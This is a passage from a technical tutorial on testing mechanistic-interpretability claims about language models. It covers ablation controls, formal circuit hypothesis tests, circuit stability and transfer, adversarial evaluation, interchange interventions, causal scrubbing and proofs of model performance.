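An effect of 0.412 nats would be ordinary if removing almost any head did similar damage, so Huang compared the selected heads with 1,000 random sets of five. Four of the selected heads were in the first two layers, where an ablation can disturb every later layer. Huang therefore also compared them with 1,000 sets that had the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set but included none of the selected heads.

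| Effect on held-out prompts, in nats | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads | 0.412 (0.353 to 0.474) | 0.586 (0.511 to 0.661) |
| Random heads | 0.029 (−0.033 to 0.113) | 0.080 (−0.026 to 0.231) |
| Layer-matched heads | 0.051 (0.001 to 0.098) | 0.054 (−0.017 to 0.128) |

The brackets show the 95% interval over prompts for the selected heads, and the range of the middle 90% of sets for the controls.

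The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the selected heads were no different from the controls. Huang calculated it as

*p* = (number of control sets that do at least as well + 1) / (number of control sets + 1).

None of the 1,000 sets in either comparison matched the selected heads, so *p* = 1/1,001, or about 0.001. This is the lowest value that 1,000 draws can give. In a very small model, the number of possible sets also limits how low the p-value can be. The three-head example has only three sets of two heads, so no choice of two can have a p-value below 1/3.

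Huang removed heads one at a time and averaged the effects, both for the five heads and for the control sets, but never removed a whole set together. In the three-head example, removing A lowers the output by 1 and removing B has no effect, so the average is 0.5, but removing both lowers the output by 4. A claim about a set needs a control in which the researcher removes or keeps whole sets.

### Effects on another task

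Heads can pass both comparisons because removing them damages the model in general. To test whether the five heads matter particularly for copying, Huang subtracted their effect on addition from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, so removing the heads also lowered the log-probability of the right sum by about 0.27 nats. Random sets had an average difference of 0.011 nats, but 7.8% of them had a difference at least as large as the selected heads did (*p* = 0.078).

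Huang had committed to one larger run with 500 prompts per task. The selected heads again had much larger effects on copying than the controls did, but the difference between tasks shrank to 0.056 nats (*p* = 0.274). In DistilGPT2 the difference was 0.492 nats (*p* = 0.001), so there is good evidence of specificity in that model but not in GPT-2 small.

Addition is also an awkward control because neither model can do it. A lower log-probability for an answer the model never gives may not reflect damage to any ability. A second task the model does well would make the comparison easier to interpret. Huang claims only that removing the five heads has a repeatable effect larger than that of the controls, and notes that the whole experiment relies on zero ablation.

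### Formal tests of published circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turns the usual criteria for circuits into five statistical tests. Each test has a null hypothesis, which the researcher rejects only if the data would be unlikely under it.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Result that supports the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit scores higher than the full model on 40 to 60% of prompts | Keep the null |
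| Independence | Once the circuit is removed, the remaining model's scores are unrelated to the full model's | Keep the null |
| Minimality | Removing a given connection matters more than removing an irrelevant one, in over 90% of comparisons | Keep the null for every connection |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits | Reject the null |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit in at most 90% of comparisons | Reject the null |

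In the first three tests, a circuit passes if the researcher finds no strong evidence against it, so passing is easier with few prompts. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss real failures.

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model, but doesn't measure by how much. A circuit that scores 1.5 above the model on half the prompts and 1.5 below it on the other half passes, while one that scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt fails.

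The independence test can reveal backup components. In the three-head example, the perfectly faithful set of A and C fails because B takes over.

To get examples of irrelevant connections for the minimality test, Shi and colleagues extended the circuit with a random path from input to output, removed one of the new connections and recorded the change in score. They repeated this 1,000 or 10,000 times to build a reference distribution for each circuit. They divided the significance threshold by the number of connections tested, so that chance alone would rarely make a useful connection look unnecessary.

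Unlike Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion, this test doesn't first remove other components. B would therefore count as unnecessary in the set of all three heads by this test, although it passes their criterion.

For the last two tests, Shi and colleagues built random circuits by adding random paths from input to output until each circuit had a chosen number of connections. They drew 100 random circuits per comparison, and at their 5% significance level, the circuit being tested has to beat at least 96 of them.

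They tested two circuits compiled with Tracr and four published circuits from trained models. One of the four, the induction circuit, continues a repeated sequence in a two-layer attention-only model. The last two columns show partial necessity, with random circuits drawn either from the connections outside the circuit or from the whole model.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Necessity, outside | Necessity, whole model |
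|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass | – | – |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Unclear | Pass | Fail |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

It is unclear whether the documentation circuit passes the minimality test. The paper's main results list it as a pass, but in the appendix fewer than half of its connections differ significantly from the reference connections. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect object circuit and 50% of those in the Greater-Than circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

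The published circuits did much better in the sufficiency test. The indirect object and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. The other two outperformed random circuits containing 30% of the connections. A large random circuit can still do badly because it is likely to leave out at least one connection necessary for the task.

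A circuit can score higher than random circuits without reflecting the model's normal mechanism. Under zero ablation, for instance, the backup head B scores higher than both A and C.

In Shi and colleagues' removal test, ablating the indirect object or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than ablating the whole model when replacement values came from corrupted prompts. This didn't happen with zero ablation. For indirect objects, one possible reason is that ablating everything leaves no preference between the two names, while ablating only the circuit leaves components that favour the wrong one.

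### Selecting again with other samples

A fixed circuit can pass all these tests even if a slightly different sample would have produced another one. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this sensitivity to the sample by repeating the whole search. They used EAP-IG, the gradient-based method, to find circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B for the indirect object task, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement.

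They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections found in both circuits divided by the number found in either. They also measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| Change to the prompts | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bootstrap samples | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
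| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

An index of 0.561 means that two circuits of the same size share about 72% of their connections. Surprisingly, resampling the old prompts changed the circuits more than rewording them did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is less sensitive to wording than individual connections are to sampling noise.

Part of the instability comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small by replacing its value on one prompt at a time. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. With gradient-based estimates it often exceeded the average, so the approximation adds a good deal of noise.

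The index is also volatile when circuits are small. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, changing the search settings produced indirect object circuits with 3 to 12 connections, and some of these circuits had almost no overlap with the typical one. These circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so they were poor explanations regardless of their overlap. Their instability is therefore weak evidence about larger, more faithful circuits.

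Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose an average index above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They warn that instability doesn't prove several circuits are equally valid, because it may come from small samples or approximation errors, which better methods could reduce.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) reduced some of this error in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. EAP-IG changes the input from a corrupted prompt to the original in small steps and averages the output's sensitivity to a connection across the steps. Their method, CEAP, instead weights each step by how much the signal on the connection changes during it. If the sensitivity is 3 in the first of two steps and 1 in the second, and the signal changes from 0 to 1 entirely in the second step, EAP-IG scores the connection 2 and CEAP scores it 1. Across four samples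 of 1,000 prompts per task, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more.

### Transfer to other prompts

Two circuits can have different connections and still work equally well. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this with a copying task in which only the rarity of the words changes. The paper covers five Pythia models and five conditions (four bands of word frequency and a mixed control), and runs the circuit search three times for each combination, which gives 75 circuits.

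Circuits from different bands had different connections, but so did circuits from repeated searches within a band. Connections found in only one band also helped on the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Different connections are therefore weak evidence of different mechanisms until a researcher has tested each circuit on the other bands' prompts.

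To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Both the comparison of connections and the transfer test distinguished the two circuits. On the main task, the transfer test could miss accuracy advantages smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The transfer test has to keep only the selected connections, because keeping every outgoing connection of the same components raised accuracy by up to 85 points and hid the differences between circuits.

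Results are less reassuring when the form of the prompt changes. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made 32 variants of four tasks by changing their syntax, complexity or subject matter, such as by making active sentences passive or using three names instead of two. For each of 136 pairs of variants, they built a circuit from the top 5% of connections on each variant and scored it on unseen prompts from the other. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit scored lower than the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

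| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The totals mostly reflect one task, since 101 of the pairs come from tracking objects. Some failures are large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit selected on questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A one-way transfer may mean that one mechanism includes the other or that they partly overlap. The overlap in connections hardly distinguishes one-way pairs from pairs that transfer both ways, with median Jaccard indices of 0.55 and 0.54 respectively.

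Testing on a mixture of prompts can hide such differences. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on an equal mixture of addition and object tracking scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on tracking. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on tracking, and the one found on tracking alone scored 0.12 on addition. Nearly all the mixed circuit's connections also appeared in one or both of these circuits, so it seems to combine two mechanisms. Researchers should therefore report faithfulness for each kind of prompt, and how well circuits transfer between kinds, as well as the overall average. The paper also suggests grouping prompts with similar patterns of important connections before searching for circuits.

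Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's circuits for grammatical agreement fell into two groups by template, and that the groups shared almost no connections. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because a task can be worded in endless ways. The lack of overlap alone doesn't establish this, as the copying experiment shows, but they also report a failed transfer, in which a circuit intervention that favoured plural verbs on one prompt favoured singular verbs on another.

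### Searching for the worst prompts

Averages can also hide failures within a single template. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the prompts on which a circuit differs most from the full model. For each of three tasks, it paired every one of 1,000 prompts with every one of 1,000 corrupted prompts, which supplied the replacement values. It then measured the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's output for each of the million pairs.

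| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst case for indirect objects was an ordinary sentence in which Tiffany and Sean go to the house and Sean gives someone a basketball. The model predicted "Tiffany", while the circuit predicted "them". Six of the ten worst pairs involved a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suggest that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Four of the six used the same sentence, but an appendix gives further evidence for the pattern. A researcher should test such a pattern on new prompts, because searching for extremes is a form of selection.

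For Python documentation, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same corrupted prompt, which led the circuit to predict "file", a name from that prompt. The Greater-Than circuit still gave the model's top answer in all ten of its worst cases.

These tests are harsher than the original tests because the corrupted prompts could differ in irrelevant details, such as the object and the place. When these details matched, the average divergence was lower, but the worst indirect object case was still more than 15 standard deviations above the mean.

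Measuring rare failures requires a large random sample, and even a large one can't set a limit on the worst case. If a circuit passes on all 100 random prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% at the 95% confidence level. For a continuous score, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,282 independent samples give a 95% chance that the sample's 96th percentile is at least as high as the true 95th percentile.

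Wu and colleagues traced extreme faithfulness ratios on single prompts mainly to division by a full-model effect close to zero. This can't explain the failures in the table, because KL divergence doesn't involve that division.

### Heads on ordinary text

Even a wide range of task prompts covers little of what an attention head does. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool for examining heads on ordinary text and used it on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. They conclude that a head's behaviour on ordinary text rarely matches what one would expect from a narrow task.

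Earlier work had identified one head as measuring the width of a line of text. On broad text, the same head also connects the pieces of long words and of years, which the model splits into tokens such as "1" and "776". The researchers found that these three behaviours accounted for most of the head's activity. Inspecting examples did not reveal that the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. They found this by varying the year in a fixed prompt.

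Another head was known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most strongly contained such a question. The head seems to help the model repeat relevant information from earlier in the text, which includes choosing an answer. A task-specific label can therefore be too narrow even when a head has a single general function.

Results on a narrow test can look convincing, as they did for a third head. The test used 185 sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of them, the head's attention from the country's name went most to the foreign city. On ordinary text, many of the head's strongest examples did not clearly fit this pattern, and some did not involve places.

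These case studies cover only a few heads, so they don't show how common such mismatches are across the model. They are still a reason to ablate the selected heads on ordinary text as well as on the task. If the model's predictions also get worse on ordinary text, the heads probably have other functions, and a label based on the task describes only part of what they do.

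## When a good fit is not a mechanistic explanation

When a few attention heads predict a model's output well, a researcher may conclude that the model uses those heads to produce it. This conclusion includes one claim about where the computation happens and another about what the heads compute. The measures described so far mostly test the first claim, and a set of heads can score well even when one or both claims are wrong.

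### Components that track the output without producing it

A component with no effect on the output can still track it if the two have a common cause. If we add to the three-head example a fourth head, D, that writes *s* to the logit difference, and a later MLP layer that cancels whatever D writes, the output is still 1.5*s*. D's contributions of 1, 2 and 3 have a correlation of 1 with the output and a covariance share of 67%, because D's contributions and the output are both proportional to the signal strength *s*. But removing D doesn't change the output, because the MLP layer then has nothing to cancel.

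Testing more prompts of the same kind wouldn't reveal this, because *s* drives both quantities on all of them. The researcher has to change D's output while keeping the prompt fixed. The choice of component to ablate also matters. Ablating only the MLP layer raises the output to 2.5*s*, and D then adds to the score, as its correlation suggested.

A component can also fit the output perfectly while lowering it, as head C does with its refitted R² of 1. Ablation reveals this too, because removing C raises the output. Accounts that disagree about the mechanism but pass the same tests are harder to deal with.

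### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examine whether the usual criteria single out one explanation. They borrow the term "identifiable" from statistics, where it means that the data determine a model's parameters uniquely. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. An explanation has to name the logic gates the network combines, such as AND and OR, and the neurons that implement them.

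The network is small enough that the researchers could run every possible circuit on its own, without the rest of the network, and keep those that always gave the right answer. For each of these, they went through the neurons layer by layer and listed the logic gates that fitted each neuron's activity. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in total.

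They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with a formula for XOR and searching for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. To test a match, they swapped the neurons' activity between inputs and checked that the output changed as the formula predicted. They tried two formulas and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total, each with different neurons or different ranges of activity.

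One neuron can fit several gates. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, so its value is 0 when both are 0, 1 when only one is 1, and 2 when both are 1. The neuron is an OR gate if we count every value above 0 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only 2 as "on".

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with formulas. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates.

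These counts probably exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. The search for circuits had no minimality requirement, so a circuit with an extra, harmless neuron counted as a different one. It also tested only the circuits' answers, and a completeness test might have eliminated many of the circuits. But the search that started from formulas did use interventions, and these still didn't distinguish between the two formulas.

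It is unclear how far the result carries over to language models, because nobody can list all the circuits in one. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why it would. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one in their experiments, and they doubt that using one more neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation.

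### Swapping a single direction

The swaps in that experiment are interchange interventions. The researcher runs the model on a base prompt, replaces part of its internal state with the same part from a run on a source prompt, and compares the new output with the one the account predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two outputs match.

One possible account of indirect object identification is that GPT-2 small determines whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, then predicts the name in the other position. If so, replacing only the position information with that from a prompt with the two names in reverse order should make the model predict the wrong name.

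The information may occupy only one direction in a component's activity, meaning a particular weighted combination of its numbers. Distributed alignment search learns this direction by adjusting it until swapping only the activity along it changes the output in the desired way.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a swap can work in a part of the model that the model does not normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number *x*. Its three hidden units have the values *x*, 0 and *x*, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but does not affect the output, and the second would affect the output but is always 0, so only the third carries *x* to the output.

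Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. We swap the component of the hidden values along the direction that weights the first two units equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had replaced the whole input. During the swap, variation in the first unit activates the second, although the network uses neither unit to copy the number.

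Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They trained one direction in the MLP of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the task, and another in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much each swap reduced the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

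| What the researchers swapped | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The part of the direction that later components use | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP layer, swapping the whole state slightly increased the model's preference for the right name, but swapping one direction removed almost half of that preference. Most of the second effect came from a part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero. The researchers also found a working direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. In the residual stream, all three swaps had similar effects, so the researchers accept that direction as one the model really uses.

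### The reply

The group that developed distributed alignment search rejected the word "illusion". *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) makes four main objections.

They argue that the test in the last row of the table rejects good directions as well as bad ones. In the copying network, the third unit is the obvious route from input to output. But most of that unit's direction has no effect through the output weights, and removing this part lowers the result of the swap from 5 to 1.8.

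The figure of 1.8 depends on the length of the remaining vector. A swap along a direction needs a vector of length 1, and this one is shorter. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling it would make the direction look worse, but in this network rescaling restores the output to 5. Rescaling also does this for the direction that combined the first two units, because only one direction in the network affects the output. The test therefore can't separate good directions from bad ones in this example, though it can in GPT-2 small, where the MLP layer's output has 768 dimensions.

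They also consider the result for the MLP layer weak, because the learned direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases. A large fall in the logit difference need not change the answer. However, a component that scores low on accuracy may still contribute. When they trained a direction in each attention head of layer 8 separately, every head scored 0%, even though a direction in the layer's whole attention output scored about 48%.

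A third objection concerns a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a direction to make a model give one fact in place of another, such as "Rome" instead of "Paris" for the Eiffel Tower. They tested each direction on the same pair of facts they had trained it on, so success shows only that some direction can force a particular answer. This objection seems right, but it doesn't affect the experiment on names, where they tested on new names and sentence templates.

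Their last objection is about interpretation. If a direction changes the output, that effect is a fact about the network, and they would count well-supported cases as evidence of hidden causal structure.

A later paper, *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), offers a way to measure what the two sides disagree about. It compares the effect of every learned direction with the effect of swapping the whole state at the same place, which involves no training. Learned directions often have the larger effect. For example, one published direction for sentiment scored 109.8%, compared with 100% for swapping the whole state.

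The three-head example shows how a part can have a larger effect than the whole. With *s* = 1 as the base and *s* = 3 as the source, swapping the outputs of all the heads raises the logit difference from 1.5 to 4.5, a change of 3. Swapping only A's output changes it by 4, and swapping only C's changes it by −1. A's effect is larger than the whole's because C's effect partly cancels it. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the effects of perpendicular directions add up in the same way, as long as the model responds roughly linearly to the swap.

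Training can then find the directions with the most extreme effects. A common training objective keeps rewarding a direction for making the desired answer more likely, even after the effect exceeds that of replacing the whole prompt. Across fourteen models, changing the objective to target the effect of replacing the whole prompt removed most of the excess in the state just before the output. In earlier layers, learned directions also changed the output at places where swapping the whole state had no significant effect, largely by changing where later attention heads attended.

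By this comparison, the direction in GPT-2's MLP layer shows what an intervention can make the model do. It is poor evidence that the layer normally passes on the names' positions, because swapping the whole layer had almost no effect. Whether "illusion" is the right word depends on which of these claims a researcher makes, and Tanyel and Ayvaz leave that question open.

Swapping the whole state can also miss A and C if their contributions are exactly opposite, because swapping both would change nothing even though both are active. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely for the MLP layer, partly because the effect didn't depend on the layer's trained weights.

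### Testing what the components compute

Causal scrubbing tests an account of what components do by swapping activations that the account treats as equivalent. Suppose a network computes XOR with two neurons. The first adds the two inputs, and the second is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The output is the first neuron minus twice the second, which gives XOR. If an account describes the first neuron as an OR gate, its values 1 and 2 both count as "on", so according to the account, exchanging them should not change the output.

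If only one input is 1, replacing the first neuron's value of 1 with 2 changes the output from 1 to 2. If both inputs are 1, replacing the neuron's value of 2 with 1 changes the output from 0 to −1. The OR account fails if we compare the exact outputs, because they depend on whether the neuron's value is 1 or 2. If we only check whether the output is above 0.5, both answers stay correct and the account passes.

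For a language model, the score is usually the share of loss recovered after the swaps. Researchers used this score to test the standard account of induction heads in a model with two attention layers and no MLP layers. Given a text about "Mr. Dursley" that ends with "Mrs. Durs", the model should continue with "ley". In the standard account, a previous token head in the first layer marks the earlier "ley" as following "urs". An induction head in the second layer uses this mark to attend to the earlier "ley" and copy it.

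The test covered words for which induction is especially helpful. When the researchers gave the two induction heads input from an unrelated text, the loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213, so these heads clearly matter. The researchers then tested where the heads get their queries and keys, which determine where they attend, and their values, which they copy. In the standard account, the queries and values come straight from the token embeddings, and the keys come from the previous token head. They replaced all the heads' other inputs with those from the unrelated text.

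| Account of the induction heads' inputs | Query | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the other first-layer heads, with their average attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also treats three first-layer heads as always attending to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

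The standard account recovered only 35% of the loss, even though it includes the right heads. These heads use more of the surrounding text than the account describes. For example, a match on several tokens in a row may have a stronger effect than a match on one.

A high score means less when the account explains less. Letting four of the first-layer heads run normally raised the score from 76% to 91%, but that version doesn't explain what those heads do. An account that treated no values as equivalent would allow no swaps, so it would recover 100% without explaining anything. The researchers also improved the account after seeing its scores, so the 86% needs to be confirmed on new text.

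Interchange interventions are stricter than causal scrubbing in one respect, because they can check that a swap produces a particular new answer, whereas causal scrubbing checks that certain swaps leave performance intact. But even a perfect accuracy score covers only the swaps that the researcher tried, and all 159 matches in the XOR network had a perfect score.

Researchers can check these tests on models with known mechanisms, such as those compiled with Tracr. Geng and colleagues used artificial models this way when they found that faithfulness can misrank circuits. If a method fails on such a model, the error is hard to dispute. Success is weaker evidence, because compiled models lack the spare and overlapping components that training tends to produce.

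A known program doesn't remove every ambiguity either. The correct circuit for Miller and colleagues' compiled program depended on the ablation method. Similarly, Makelov and colleagues show that if we describe the copying network's hidden layer with a different set of axes, the direction they call illusory takes the place of the third unit. They prefer the original description because heads and MLP layers in real models do different kinds of work, so mixing their activity would give a less natural account.

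### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

A good account of a mechanism should make it easier to prove something about the model. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use such accounts to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs. They assume that whatever an account leaves out reduces accuracy as much as it could. This resembles ablation, except that the replacement is the worst possible value.

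In the three-head example, suppose we know that A writes 2*s* and that the other heads together never write less than −1.5. The output is at least 0.5, 2.5 or 4.5 for *s* = 1, 2 or 3, so the model must be right on every prompt. If we know only that the other heads together never write less than −3, the lowest possible outputs are −1, 1 and 3. We can guarantee the right answer on only two thirds of the prompts, although the model is right on all of them.

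Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They found that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the one below it, and copies what it attends to. They then wrote 102 kinds of proof that used this account to different degrees. The table shows three of them, with averages over the 151 models.

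| Method of proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every possible input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check attention, copying and the direct route separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full account of attention and copying | 2 million | 70.2% |

Trying every input gives a model's exact accuracy without any understanding of how the model works, but the number of inputs soon becomes too large. Shorter proofs avoid most of these checks by relying on an explanation of the mechanism. A proof should therefore be judged by both its length and the strength of its guarantee. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the mechanism, and report suggestive evidence that more faithful explanations gave better guarantees.

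A guarantee can be as low as 70.2% without the account being about 30% wrong, because the proof must allow for the effects of the unexplained parts of the model combining in the worst way, even if each has only a small effect. This worst-case assumption weakens the guarantee more as components are added, which the researchers identify as a major obstacle to applying the method to larger models. Some equally short proofs guaranteed an accuracy of practically zero. A different account might also support the same guarantee, so a proof doesn't establish that its account is the only one.

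### Prediction or correspondence

These tests do not settle the disagreement about what an explanation is for. On one view, understanding a model means correctly predicting the effects of interventions on it. COAR is close to this view, because researchers judge its weights by how well they predict the effects of ablations. Méloux and colleagues describe a similar pragmatic position, in which several incompatible explanations can be acceptable if each helps people predict or control the model.

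The case for this view is that predictions can be checked, while there may be no single correct way to divide a network into parts. Similarly, in physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world differently but predict the same results. Someone who wants to edit or steer a model may also not need distinctions that never affect the outcome.

Philosophers who study mechanisms often set a stricter standard. They require the parts of an explanation to correspond to real parts of the system, and the relations between those parts to match how the real parts affect one another. Without this requirement, a formula that summarises a set of results would count as an explanation of them.

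The three-head example gives this view some support. For *s* = 2, the formula 4*a* + 3*b* − 3*ab* − *c* predicts the output for every combination of kept and removed heads, but the formula doesn't show how B responds to A. B might switch on only when A's output is zero, or it might write three quarters of any difference between 2*s* and A's actual output. Both mechanisms fit all eight combinations. If a researcher doubles A's output instead of removing it, the logit difference is 7 with the switch and 4 with the proportional response.

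A defender of prediction can fairly reply that the formula needs testing on more kinds of intervention. This brings the two views closer, because an account that correctly predicted the effect of every possible change to every part would describe most of what the stricter standard requires. In practice, researchers test only a few kinds of change, so an account can predict their results well and still describe the wrong mechanism.

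In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) provide evidence on both views. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. The training data fitted two rules equally well. One rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires correct nesting. The string "))((" satisfies the first rule but not the second. No such strings appeared in training, so the researchers could use them to see which rule each model had learned.

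Researchers looked for attention heads that distinguish the positions where a string breaks the nesting rule from those where it doesn't. Models with heads that did this on familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to new strings. Ablation showed that some of these heads suppress the rule, although the correlation suggests that they carry it out. In a second experiment, with 79 models that turn English statements into questions, a similar attention pattern predicted which rule a model would apply to new sentences, but ablating the heads did not change the models' behaviour on those sentences.

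Li and colleagues treat the heads they identify as predictors of which rule a model will follow. They compare them to traits that geneticists find together without one causing the other, such as red hair and tolerance to painkillers. The heads and the rule may have a common cause, as D and the output do in the extended three-head example. This makes the heads useful for prediction, but ablating a suppressing head to weaken the rule would strengthen it.

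The results pose problems for both views. A wrong account of the mechanism predicted behaviour well, so good predictions don't confirm an account, and the forecast didn't require knowing the mechanism. But predicting the effects of interventions couldn't replace predicting behaviour either, because the effects of ablating heads on familiar strings correlated only weakly with the effects on new ones.

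Some of the models also classified new strings by their first bracket alone. They did not use this shortcut on familiar strings, so no test on those strings would have shown that it mattered. The researchers suspect that the shortcut was left over from early in training.

The forecasts also depended on comparing many models trained on the same task. A researcher studying a single large language model usually doesn't have a set of models like this to compare, and can't tell from that model alone whether an attention pattern is correlated with a particular rule.

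### A ladder of claims

The claim that components explain a behaviour can be anything from a correlation to a full account of a mechanism. Stronger claims need additional kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The components' contributions track the output | A good fit on prompts not used for fitting, including within each template |
| The components affect the output | Ablations that do more than ablations of matched random components |
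| We can predict the effect of removing them | Accurate predictions for combinations not used for fitting, at the sizes that the claim covers |
| They are enough to produce the behaviour | Faithfulness with the complement ablated, compared with random sets and with no components kept |
| No other components can do the same job | Small gaps after removing the same components from the set and the full model, including in a targeted search |
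| They compute what the account describes | Swaps of equivalent activity that change nothing, and other swaps that produce the predicted new answers |
| The account describes the model's normal mechanism | Correct predictions for new prompts and new kinds of intervention, where rival accounts predict something else |

Passing one test in the table doesn't guarantee passing the ones above it. Head B, for example, is perfectly faithful under zero ablation but fails the first two tests. Each claim therefore needs its own test. Swapping a learned direction also needs to be compared with swapping the whole component, because training can produce a successful swap in a place that the model doesn't normally use.
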